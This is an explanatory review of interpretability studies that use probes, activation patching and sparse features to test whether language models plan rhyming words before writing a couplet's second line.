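Rhyming couplets make it easier to distinguish decodable information from information the model uses. Given a first line that ends in "fright", a model has to write a second line that ends in a word such as "night". In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied this task in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

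They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens after the line break. In the larger models, probes did much better on the vectors at the line break than on those at the first word of the new line. As a control, they trained probes to predict ordinary text eight tokens ahead, and these did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

Ma and Rui then used patching to test whether the models used this information. They copied the vectors at one token from a first line ending in "fear" into the same place in a first line ending in "fright", and checked whether the model's second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the vectors at all layers, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. Each figure comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each.

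| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the vectors at the line break. The other models seem to get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when it is needed, even though probes could decode the rhyme at the line break in some of them. A researcher who had used only probes would have wrongly concluded that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also relied on the vectors at the line break.

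In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the vectors at the last word stopped working at around layer 30, just as replacing them at the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Changing only what these heads moved from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of completions. Replacing the whole vector at a single layer changed it in at most 63%.

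Even this result may not show a plan. The five heads bring information about a past word to the line break, and the edit changed the sound at the end of the next line without selecting a particular word. The vectors at the line break may record that the next line has to rhyme with "fright" without representing "night" or any of the words leading up to it. To find a plan in the stricter sense, we would need to change the intended word from "night" to "light", which keeps the rhyme, and see whether the words before it changed to suit it.

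### Six failed methods and one success

Researchers at Anthropic reported something closer to this in 2025. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found sparse features for possible rhyming words that were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and they could change the line's ending by editing these features. They found the features with cross-layer transcoders. These learn sparse features as an autoencoder does, but are trained to reproduce the outputs of the transformer's feedforward networks in the same layer and later ones.

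Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to replicate the finding in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Six methods never made Gemma produce a chosen rhyming word. A seventh, which suppressed the sparse features for the natural rhyme and activated a feature for another word, worked in some cases. In one poem that the model would normally have rhymed with "about", activating the feature for "around" at the final token raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457. Activating it at any earlier token had almost no effect.

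Jacopin concludes that, of the methods tested, only sparse features revealed the plan. But the comparison doesn't show that sparse features made the difference. According to the paper's appendix, four of the six failed methods also activated sparse features, but chose them differently. The fifth added the average difference between vectors from prompts with two different rhyme endings, and the sixth copied the vector from another prompt. Unlike the seventh method, which succeeded, none of the six suppressed the natural rhyme first. The six also counted as successful only if the chosen word became the most likely one, while the seventh only had to raise its probability. Of the 136 combinations of prompt and replacement rhyme that Jacopin tried with the seventh method, only nine gave the new word a probability of at least 0.1.

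The choice of token may matter too. Jacopin copied vectors at the final token of the prompt, while Ma and Rui copied them at the word that set the rhyme. Ma and Rui's edit changed the rhyme in 59% of completions from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They also changed rhymes in the three largest models by adding average differences, much like Jacopin's fifth method. So methods without sparse features can redirect a rhyme, at least in other models and when any word with the right sound counts as a success.

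It is also doubtful that Jacopin's successful edit changed a plan. The prompt ended just before the rhyming word, so at the final token the model was choosing its next word. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin reports that the same edit at the line break had no effect in these models. The result therefore shows control over the next action, whereas the finding in Claude concerned a word several steps ahead.

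Sparse methods can also miss a subject. Jacopin searched about 2.5 million features of Gemma 2 2B for ones specific to programming or cooking. All 1,883 apparent matches for code and 628 for cooking were false. The feature for "long" referred to length rather than a type of number, and the one for "ground" referred to the sense in "ground floor" rather than "ground beef". Jacopin notes that the model may still plan code or recipes in a way that these features do not capture.
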